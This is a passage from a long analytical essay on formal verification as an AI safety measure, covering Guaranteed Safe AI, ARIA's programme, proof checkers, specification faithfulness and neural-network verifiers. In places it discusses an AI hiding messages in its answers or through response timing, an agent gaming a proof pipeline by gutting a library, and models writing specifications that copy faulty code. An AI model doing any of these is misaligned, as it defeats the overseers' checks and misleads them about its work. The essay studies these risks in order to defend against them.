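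Even with complete biological laws, predicting what a sequence does to a body would require measurements of that body, and an AI can be good at finding proofs without having those measurements. A laboratory that bought the machine would also have to establish that its device was the one described in the proof, with no substituted parts or hidden circuits. A narrower property would be much easier to prove, such as that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list. That property concerns strings of letters, just as the gate's property concerns account numbers. But deciding what belongs on the list would still require biological knowledge, and the machine could make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed without violating the property.

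Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of methods. The objection that it moves the problem shows that a guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong. Showing that the guarantee is no better than a test would also require showing that the new problem is as hard as the old one, and defenders of world models reply that it is easier to check. They have a good case for the payment gate, but the new problem looks harder for DNA and the human body.

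Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This objection concerns whether anything can be proved about the model at all, and it does not affect the gate.

In 2017, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argued more generally that computer security researchers keep confusing deductive statements, which follow from definitions and assumptions, with claims about the world, which need observation and should be open to refutation. The company's claim that its money is safe is a claim about the world, because a bank statement showing a payment to an unapproved payee would refute it. The same bank statement would not refute the theorem about the gate, which is deductive.

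### Who checks the definitions and the checker

DeMillo and Lipton returned to their old argument after OpenAI released its mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they contend that such proofs still depend on definitions that people have to examine. Before an AI model can prove a conjecture in Lean, someone or something must translate the conjecture into formal terms. If the translation is wrong, Lean may accept a flawless proof of a different statement. They report that mathematicians had to spend days on the definitions before they could assess the manuscripts.

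One historical example of an unstated assumption is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8-12+6=2$. But $V-E+F$ is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside it. Euler had tacitly assumed solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians took about another century to find a definition that excluded the exceptions.

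Definitions can mislead testers as well. If a test program counts only payments to unsigned accounts as failures, it will pass a gate that pays the same supplier forty times. Tests have an advantage when people look at the results, because people can recognise a bad outcome that nobody had defined beforehand. The programmer in Smith's example discovered the faulty specification by running the program and seeing 1 and 14.

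DeMillo and Lipton's other argument is a regress. To accept a checked proof, they write, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the Lean kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's code is not enough to trust the program, because one must also trust the tools that compile and run it. They also point to invalid proofs that Lean accepted in 2026, and warn of a "single point of collapse" if one such error spreads through a shared library.

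The language model's reasoning does not belong on that list, because bad reasoning would do no harm if the resulting proof passed a sound kernel. Most of the other items affect tests too, since a tester's programs also depend on a compiler and an operating system. DeMillo and Lipton count machine checking among the grounds for rational belief, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a proof nobody can follow is merely dogmatic assertion.

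The gate's guarantee depends on the proof checker, but a direct test of the gate does not. A soundness bug could let the checker approve a gate that pays unsigned accounts. A tester who tried to pay one of those accounts would see the payment go through, even though the checker had approved the gate.

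## The view that a proof moves uncertainty to premises that are easier to check

Hatfield-Dodds complained that a safety proof only moves the problem. People who hold the third view agree, but think moving it to the premises is worthwhile. They accept that nobody has proved the premises, but claim that a few written premises are easier to examine than everything a large AI system might do under attack. That comparison could hold for a payment gate but not for a DNA synthesiser.

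### A model, a specification and a verifier

Hatfield-Dodds criticised Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In these approaches, a powerful AI proposes an action or a piece of code. A world model predicts what would follow, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The proposal takes effect only if a verifier establishes that, relative to the world model, it meets the specification. The payment gate is a very small system of this type.

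The paper grades all three parts by how rigorous they are. World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, only what the training data implies about the world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that people cannot interpret, and level 2 is a learned model that they can at least test. Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires safety in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context.

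Verifiers are ranked on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), written by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the upper levels. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier's estimate of a risk provably approaches the right answer if the computation runs for long enough. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier produces a bound that is already valid. These two pairs of levels differ in kind, although putting tests and proofs on one scale suggests a difference in degree. An estimate that is still converging may be too low when the developer stops the computation, whereas a valid bound can be too low only if the model is wrong.

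The bound makes the guarantee quantitative. In Ammann's example, the chance that part of a system exceeds 15°C during its operation is at most 1 percent. Unlike the theorem about the gate, such a guarantee allows for failure, so it has to state a period or a number of uses. Small risks add up over many uses, as they did for the filter that stops 99 percent of attacks. If each decision has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm, whatever happened before it, the risk over a thousand decisions is at most about 0.1 percent, but over a million decisions it could be as high as 63 percent.

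### Leaving the search to an untrusted AI

The third view relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. Someone asked to factorise 8,051 has to try one number after another, but can check the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. Similarly, every line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a small checker can go through the lines in order mechanically.

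Finding proofs has taken a lot of work. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day for each line of kernel code. Kleppmann expects AI to do most of this work, and argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

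According to *Lean*, a talk by the proof checker's chief architect (De Moura, 2026), a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving has already translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. People can export a Lean proof and check it with a different program, so they don't have to trust the AI or rely on a single checker.

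The same division of labour works for objects other than line-by-line proofs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes certificates. These are compact mathematical objects that establish a property and are far easier to check than to find. The gate's invariant is a simple example, since an AI could guess it and a checker would only need to confirm it.

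Checkers also give an AI less room to cheat. Dalrymple, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), said that a trusted kernel is much harder to game than a set of tests, because the AI must prove that its code is correct in all cases. Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That claim looks too strong after the faults testers found in Lean's kernel in 2026.

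None of this makes the premises any easier to check. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but calls this progress because writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. Supporting the third view would instead require showing that judging the specification is easier than judging the system by its behaviour.

### Guarantees from an inexact model

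Andrew Dickson, another critic of the plan, argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proof would be about a severely simplified model of the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that the model need not be exact if it is a sound overapproximation. Such a model allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more, so whatever is safe in the model is also safe in the world.

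Ammann's illustration is a model that keeps a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting what the temperature will be. To put numbers on it, suppose the temperature $T$ of a heated tank changes each minute to

$$T' = 0.9\,T + 4 + w,$$

where $w$ covers draughts, uneven heating and everything else nobody has modelled. The model assumes only that $w$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If $T$ is at most 45, then $T'$ is at most $40.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 45$. A tank that starts at or below 45 degrees therefore never gets hotter than that. Nobody needs to know the exact starting temperature, which answers Dickson's further objection that a guarantee would need complete data about initial conditions. The premise left over is that $w$ never exceeds 0.5, and engineers can compare that with a year of readings.

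But engineers can prove less with a cautious model. If they could promise only that $w$ stays below 1.5, the model would allow the tank to approach 55 degrees, and they would lose the guarantee even if the real tank never got that hot. Hatfield-Dodds commented under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models that still allow useful proofs. One of Ammann's own examples does little to answer this objection. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and approximated the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the approximation had no certified error bound. The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee.

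Ammann's second safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. If a fault pushes $w$ to 3, a tank at 45 degrees rises to 47.5. This is outside what the model allows, so the monitor can turn off the heater before the tank reaches 50. But if the fault pushes $w$ to 20, the tank passes 50 before the monitor can detect a mismatch.

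Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee. This confuses the claim that the tank is safe if the model is right with the claim that the tank is safe. An engineer can be sure of the first and still want to know whether the model is right today. The objection is fairer as a complaint about the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on the approach, wrote that the name was a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

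Dickson had accused advocates of guaranteed assurance of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that a proof can also establish a bound on a probability, so certainty and a rough estimate aren't the only options. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can verify a large model's weights, but replies that the guarantee concerns what the AI's outputs do in the world model. If guarantees hold only for short periods, a developer can verify that the backup controller could still rescue the system after the next two steps, and keep repeating the check. The specification has to cover only the states the system must avoid, not everything people value. To show that a certificate belongs to a particular machine, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which works only if people can also trust the hardware.

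Hatfield-Dodds had spoken of a thousand years of microbiology when discussing DNA synthesis, but Ammann suggests a shortcut. He argues that we can guarantee a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refusing anything that might let the virus in, without simulating a body. Because this is an overapproximation, it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It needs a model that never misses a match, and it assumes that a virus has no other way into a cell.

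Omohundro replied under the same post that his original proposal with Tegmark had been more modest. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those, so the biological judgement would stay with the board.

### People as part of the world

Ammann wants Guaranteed Safe AI to contain systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A reader asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is a hard question for the plan, and Ammann had already conceded part of it in the post. The approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but Ammann doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

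A second reader based an answer on Ammann's reply to a different worry, that an AI might hide messages in its solutions. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and unique. The AI can then only give the answer or decline to, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, its choice among them could convey ten bits. As a model of psychology, the reader assumed that no message shorter than $N$ bits can harm anyone, so people would use the system at most $N$ times.

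The same reader recognized that nobody knows a safe value for $N$ and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits in a year. The reader also noted that the AI might leak information through the time it takes to answer.

A conventional program can count bits, so part of a question about minds becomes checkable. The rest now depends on the choice of $N$, which can't be tested directly without exposing people to the danger. The restriction is also severe. The first reader wanted to know how much economically valuable work would still be possible under it, since an email to a customer, for example, never has a single correct wording.

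### What makes a premise easier to check

A premise is easier to check if it is short enough to read closely and public, so that outsiders can look for faults in it. If it is also stable, earlier checks remain useful. When many systems rely on the same premise, their developers share the work of examining it, and a failure in one system alerts the developers of the others. It helps if people can test the premise on its own, without waiting for the whole system to fail. They should also be able to notice a failure in time to limit the damage.

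The soundness of the proof checker is the easiest of the gate's six premises to check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs rival checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Running that test puts no money at risk. The consistency of the logic is also a short, public and stable premise that a great many proofs share, though the only direct way to test it is to look for a contradiction.

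The assumption that the signatures are hard to forge has most of the same advantages, but its failure might not be discovered promptly. Someone who finds a fast way to forge signatures can keep it secret, and the forged payments would look normal in the gate's log. Whether the owner has kept the key secret is a separate question, and other companies' experience provides little evidence about it.

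Compilers and processors have millions of users who would notice many of their faults. But they are also large and complicated, manufacturers keep much of a processor's design secret, and new versions continue to appear.

The gate's specification fits on one line, but only this company uses it, and the owner has to reconsider it whenever the business changes. If it omits a limit on repeat payments, for example, the owner may not find out until those payments appear on a bank statement.

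The remaining premise, that every payment passes through the gate, has the fewest of these advantages. Checking it means listing everything the agent can reach, and the list changes each time someone gives the agent a new tool. But the company can help make this premise true by deleting the card number from the mailbox or asking the bank to accept instructions only from the gate. It has no comparable way to remove every email that might fool the language model.

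Moving the uncertainty to the premises therefore looks worthwhile for the gate, although the premises that are easiest to check have the least to do with the company's own business. For a system that acts on people's bodies or beliefs, far more of the uncertainty would be about the world model, and few of these advantages would apply.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

Hatfield-Dodds also called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair so soon after the paper came out, and pointed to projects ARIA was funding as tests. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. Dalrymple launched it and now advises it, and Ammann has taken over as director. It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

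The programme's plans have changed a good deal. According to Ammann's thesis, it set out to show that AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and verification instead.

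ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The first-round projects continue. One is on pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, and Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

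Neither explanation is that world models were too hard to build. But the programme's main demonstrations will now come from software, where a model is easiest to get right, so they will do less to settle the dispute with Hatfield-Dodds about the physical world. They could still show how reliable the premises of verified software are. Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding tools to help people audit both. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to do adversarial evaluation.

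## Does the specification say what was meant?

The payment gate's first premise is that the specification matches what the owner meant. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that no proof covers the step from an informal idea to a formal statement. All three views are compatible with this, but they differ on whether people can check that step more easily than the whole system.

In 2026 AI agents began to write proofs in bulk. Each proof needs a specification, so projects now need specifications in bulk too.

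### Specifications made from existing tests

One way to get specifications is to reuse tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that pass a string of bytes to a library so that a tester can try random inputs and see whether anything crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain one.

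Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that make invalid memory accesses cause a crash instead of silent damage. It then combines this program with Theorem's formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes. Software generates the specification from these parts, and nobody writes any of it by hand. If $H$ is the compiled program and $x$ its input, the specification is roughly

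$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x|<64\ \text{MB}\;\Rightarrow\;H(x)\ \text{ends without a crash}\bigr),$$

for every memory layout and every response from the operating system that the model allows. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new specification for the patched program. An agent could abuse this by rewriting a library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The project therefore penalises patches, gives credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs patches for auditing.

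The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses, typically with about 600,000 lines of Rocq each. It also found hundreds of bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. A few appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. This is a fairly direct comparison between testing and proof, because both used the same harnesses to look for the same crashes. It supports the first view's claim that a proof covers cases that tests miss. But some of the bugs might have been found without proofs, just by having a capable AI study the code closely.

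Lim and colleagues say users still have to trust that the harness and the theorem express the intended idea of correctness, that the models of the processor and operating system are faithful, and that Rocq and the computer it runs on work properly. The proofs also cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs. Most of the theorems prove only that a library doesn't crash when the harness uses it, although Anthropic introduced the project by saying that defenders need ways to prove code "free of bugs". Some harnesses check more, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original.

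### A bug on the second read

A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order because it is designed to feed in random bytes quickly. Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show what a proof about such a harness can miss.

Their example library lets a program read a block of data in pieces. One function opens a block of $n$ bytes and sets a position marker $p$ to 0, and another closes the block. The read function copies up to $k$ bytes starting at $p$, then moves $p$ forward by the number of bytes copied. If a program asks for more bytes than remain, the read function should reduce the request to $n-p$ bytes, but it mistakenly reduces it only to $n$.

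The harness opens a block, reads from it once with $k=64$, and closes it. On that first read $p$ is 0, so $n-p$ equals $n$ and the mistake makes no difference. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true, and the method can prove it for every input up to 64 MB.

Suppose another program opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes at a time. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and sets $p$ to 40, leaving 24 bytes. On the second read, the function doesn't reduce the request, because 40 is less than 64, and it copies bytes 40 to 79. The block ends at byte 63, so the last 16 bytes come from the memory after it, which could contain someone's password. The program has used the library properly, because these functions are meant for reading in pieces.

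Random testing with this harness would never find the bug either, because the harness never reads twice. The example therefore shows a weakness in the specification and gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs. The danger is that people will see "verified" on the library and assume the theorem covers their own program.

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which treat the input bytes as instructions for which function to call next. Different inputs then produce different sequences of calls, including two reads in a row. The harness skips illegal calls, such as reading from a block that nobody has opened, because a crash after one of those would be the caller's fault. An AI agent works out which calls are legal from the library's code and documentation, and writes the rules about order in temporal logic. The rule for reading is

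$$(\neg\mathit{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{open})\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\bigl(\mathit{close}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}(\neg\mathit{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{open})\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{X}$ means "from the next step", and $a\ \mathbf{W}\ b$ means that $a$ holds until $b$ happens, or forever if $b$ never happens. In words, no read comes before the first opening or between a closing and the next opening.

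Lim and colleagues built verification harnesses for 29 of the libraries. On average, these call 89.3 percent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 percent for the fuzz harnesses. The proofs are still to come, and the team has published the harnesses as a challenge to others. Proofs for these harnesses will be harder because a prover can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls and needs an invariant instead. For the example library, the invariant is that $p$ never exceeds $n$. The faulty code breaks it on the second read, when $p$ reaches 80.

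A verification harness is also a specification and can also be too narrow. The published harness for the example library takes the length of each block from a single byte, so it never opens a block longer than 255 bytes, whereas the old harness allowed 64 MB. It also keeps only one block open at a time, although the paper acknowledges that a program may have several open. The harness would therefore miss a bug that appears only in long blocks or only with two blocks open. A reader can spot these gaps because the harness is about 50 lines long. Lim and colleagues built no harness for two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because it would have been too large for people to review properly. This limits the third view, since a specification may be easier to check than a system only if it is short.

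### How often formal statements miss their requirement

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in specifications written by language models. The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. Three models each received the contest problem in English and a program, with no hint about whether the program worked, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

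A wrong program should fail a specification that is faithful to the problem. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs had a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors or misdescribed the problem.

The worst outcome, a wrong program that passes, occurred with 33 of the 903 wrong programs for GPT-5.5, 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 for GPT-5.4-mini. In more than half of these cases, the specification described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required.

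Few correct programs passed either. With GPT-5.5, 126 did, so about one pass in five belonged to a wrong program. With GPT-5.4-mini, only 73 did, so more than half of the passes belonged to wrong programs. These shares depend on the benchmark, which contains more wrong programs than correct ones, and the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off. Even so, a pass was poor evidence that a program was right when the model that wrote the specification had seen the program first.

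One of the contest problems suggests that models copy the code because a copied specification is easier to prove. The task is to count the cells at stage $n$ of a shape that starts as a single cell and grows at each stage by adding every neighbouring cell. A correct program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification stating that the answer is $2n(n-1)+1$, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it was also given the problem, it wrote a definition that followed the growth of the shape, and the verifier could not complete the proof. The copied specification would have passed even if the program's formula had been wrong, because it repeats that formula.

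In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report similar findings from other studies. In one, an AI agent got 89.5 percent of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. In another, Cornish and colleagues gave translation models deliberately false steps, such as "$3^x=5$, so $3^{x+2}=51$". The right answer is 45, because $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. One model translated the step into Lean with $x$ as a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof of the false step.

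A formal description can also match the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying method. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, specifications in this benchmark scored close to 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

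These figures are all for statements that AI models wrote and no expert corrected. Careful human review should give better results, although researchers have also found wrong specifications in verified cryptographic code.

### Ways to check a specification

If the owner wrote the intention down formally so that a prover could compare it with the specification, it would become a second specification, which might also be wrong. Some ideas have no agreed formal definition. The available checks can reveal mistakes, but each misses some.

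One check is to translate the specification back into plain language and compare it with the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this with two language models. One model describes the specification in English, and the other compares that description with the request. The first model isn't shown the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification even when part of the requirement is missing. For instance, if a specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

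Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a statement in one of four formal languages. Some pairs matched, and others contained a planted mismatch, such as a changed number or "for some" in place of "for all". About a third of the pairs had rewrites that kept the meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatches caught. A single model that saw both texts scored 79.6 to 84.0 percent, depending on the language, and the two-model tool scored 87.9 to 93.1 percent.

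Most of the tool's improvement over a single model given a list of errors to look for came from accepting more of the matching pairs. On Lean statements, the tool caught 88.4 percent of the mismatches, while the single model caught 95.9 percent. Someone relying on a specification for safety would probably prefer the single model there, since a false alarm takes some reading time and a missed mismatch may go unnoticed. The study also doesn't measure how often mismatches occur in practice, because the researchers planted them. All 182 of the mismatched examples in the programming language Dafny still passed verification, so the verifier did not help detect them.

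An accurate translation can also fail to reveal an omission in the specification. The translation for the payment gate would read, "The gate never pays an account the owner has not signed." The owner could agree with every word without noticing that this doesn't rule out forty payments to the same supplier.

Testing the specification on examples is more likely to reveal this. Someone could show the owner several payment logs, including one with forty payments to one supplier, and ask which are acceptable. The specification allows that log, but the owner would reject it. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, automate part of this. Their tool, Monty, generates several formal versions of an English sentence, translates them back to check for missing clauses, and runs them against the code. If two plausible versions remain, it finds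 a case where they give different results and asks the user about it.

On one set of tasks, Monty raised its share of correct answers from 75 to 91.6 percent with a fairly small model. In these experiments, a program that knew the right answers played the user. Real users may not have decided what they want in unusual cases, though being asked could prompt them to decide. Like other tests, the method covers only the cases that a person or program tries.

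A specification may also describe existing software, and people can then test it against that software. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. These tests can show that a copy behaves like CPython, but not that CPython behaves as it should. Writing the proofs required stating exactly what happens in every odd case, which led to 418 bug reports about CPython. About 55 of them concern faults that let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt memory.

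People can also check a specification by proving things that ought to follow from it. The gate's owner might expect that no supplier receives more than the total of its invoices. An attempt to prove this from the specification would fail and expose the missing limit. The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 did something similar on a larger scale. In 2009 they had proved only that the kernel's code matched its specification. Later they proved that the specification implies security properties they had wanted all along, such as confidentiality. That proof excludes timing channels, which can leak secrets through how long an operation takes, so engineers have to address those empirically. The seL4 project also cautions that users may have expectations that none of its proved properties capture.

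*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents connected Signal's machine code to properties that users care about, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing current keys does not reveal past messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then had to prove exactly what had been approved. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Reviewers therefore have roughly one line to examine for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still far more than the gate's single line. The top-level properties are also formal statements, so people have to compare them with what Signal's users want.

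Another check is to have different people write the program and the specification. De Millo and colleagues worried that people adjust the two to fit each other, which is harder when the specification is already public. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Outsiders can read it, and an agent cannot weaken it to make a proof succeed.

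Two authors can also write specifications separately and use a prover to check for differences. A difference shows that at least one specification is wrong or that the request was ambiguous, but agreement may only mean that both authors overlooked the same thing. Andrews and Zhang accept a function only after an agent that did not write it has reviewed the work. The review is less independent if both agents run on the same model, because they may misread the code in the same way.

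### Results that would favour each view

If the third view is right, people should find mistakes more easily in specifications than in systems. A fair test would plant equally serious mistakes in both, give reviewers equal time for each, and count how many they found. Amster and colleagues tested only specifications, and used AI models as the reviewers.

Wang and colleagues made a comparison that comes closer. They checked how well their formal specifications predicted whether a program met its requirement, and found that HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary English, predicted this better. This is weak evidence against the third view, because going through a formal specification did worse than examining the program directly. The evidence is weak because the comparison counted every failed proof as a verdict that the program was wrong, and the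 verifier failed to prove most of the correct programs. Better proof tools could reverse the result without any improvement in the specifications.

The second view would gain support if verified systems failed in practice about as often as tested systems that do similar work and face similar attacks. That would suggest that mistakes in specifications and other premises were cancelling out any benefit from the proofs.

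A record of where failures occur would be the most useful evidence on the first view. If a difference in kind matters in practice, verified systems should almost never violate the property someone proved, even when they fail in other ways, while tested systems should keep violating the properties they were tested for. The libraries in Anthropic's project fit the prediction about tested systems, since they still contained crashes that their own fuzz harnesses were supposed to find. Checking the prediction about verified systems would require years of use and a count of how often the 239 verified programs crash on inputs within the stated limit.

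## Concepts with no formal definition: perception and natural language

People can write a specification for a payment gate, though it may leave something out. They can also specify that a sorting program must output exactly the items in its input, with each item no larger than the next. Nobody has a comparable rule for "there is a pedestrian ahead", "this message is an instruction" or "this answer is harmful".

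A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Some grids show a pedestrian, but the only known way to tell which ones is to ask a person or use a neural network trained on people's answers. If engineers could write down a rule for identifying them, they could run it as a program and wouldn't need the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems that contain such networks, calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. Harm also depends on circumstances. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

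Researchers therefore prove properties that they can write down, and it takes evidence to connect those properties with the ones people care about.

### Local robustness

The usual substitute is local robustness. Let $f$ be a network that assigns a label to an image, let $x$ be one particular image, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small distance. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\forall x'\;\bigl(\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=f(x)\bigr).$$

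Here $\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The property holds if the label stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers began studying it because changes too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image.

The formula compares the network's answers only with each other. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier answers "pedestrian" if the brightnesses add up to more than 1 and "clear road" otherwise. For the image $(0.2,\,0.3)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the altered brightnesses add up to at most $0.3+0.4=0.7$, so the answer is always "clear road" and the classifier is robust there. If the image shows a pedestrian in dark clothing, that answer is wrong even though the classifier is robust. If the image $(0.55,\,0.5)$ also shows a pedestrian, the classifier answers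 correctly, but it is not robust there because lowering both brightnesses by 0.1 brings the sum to 0.85 and changes the answer.

Requiring robustness at every possible image would make things worse, because the classifier would have to give every image the same label. Ten steps of at most 0.1 per pixel can turn any image into any other, and none of those steps would be allowed to change the label.

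Researchers often start from a test image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to all nearby images. The person supplies the right answer for only one image at a time, and the method assumes that this answer also holds for the nearby images. If a pedestrian is only 0.1 brighter than the road, changes of 0.1 can erase the pedestrian, and a network that keeps its label is then wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reported that robust classifiers made many errors of this kind, as judged by people who viewed the altered images.

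### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests the programs, called verifiers, that look for such proofs. For each problem, a verifier has a limited time to prove that a network satisfies a given property or to find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up's developers had built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

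Verifiers have become much faster. The ACAS Xu problems concern small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They originally took anywhere from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network, but each property concerns a single photograph, and some allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to verify. A set of problems designed for transformers used two image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another verifier reported proofs of all 200. However, the designers had removed most cases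 with a known attack, so these problems would do little to expose a verifier that reported false proofs.

Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Randomized smoothing, an alternative to these verifiers, certifies robustness from random samples, so its guarantee is statistical.

The competition also shows that training a network to withstand larger changes can make it less accurate on unaltered images. One network, which its developer had trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 83.54 percent of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.04 percent as both correct and robust. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57.19 percent of the unaltered images correctly, and the certified share fell to 35.49 percent.

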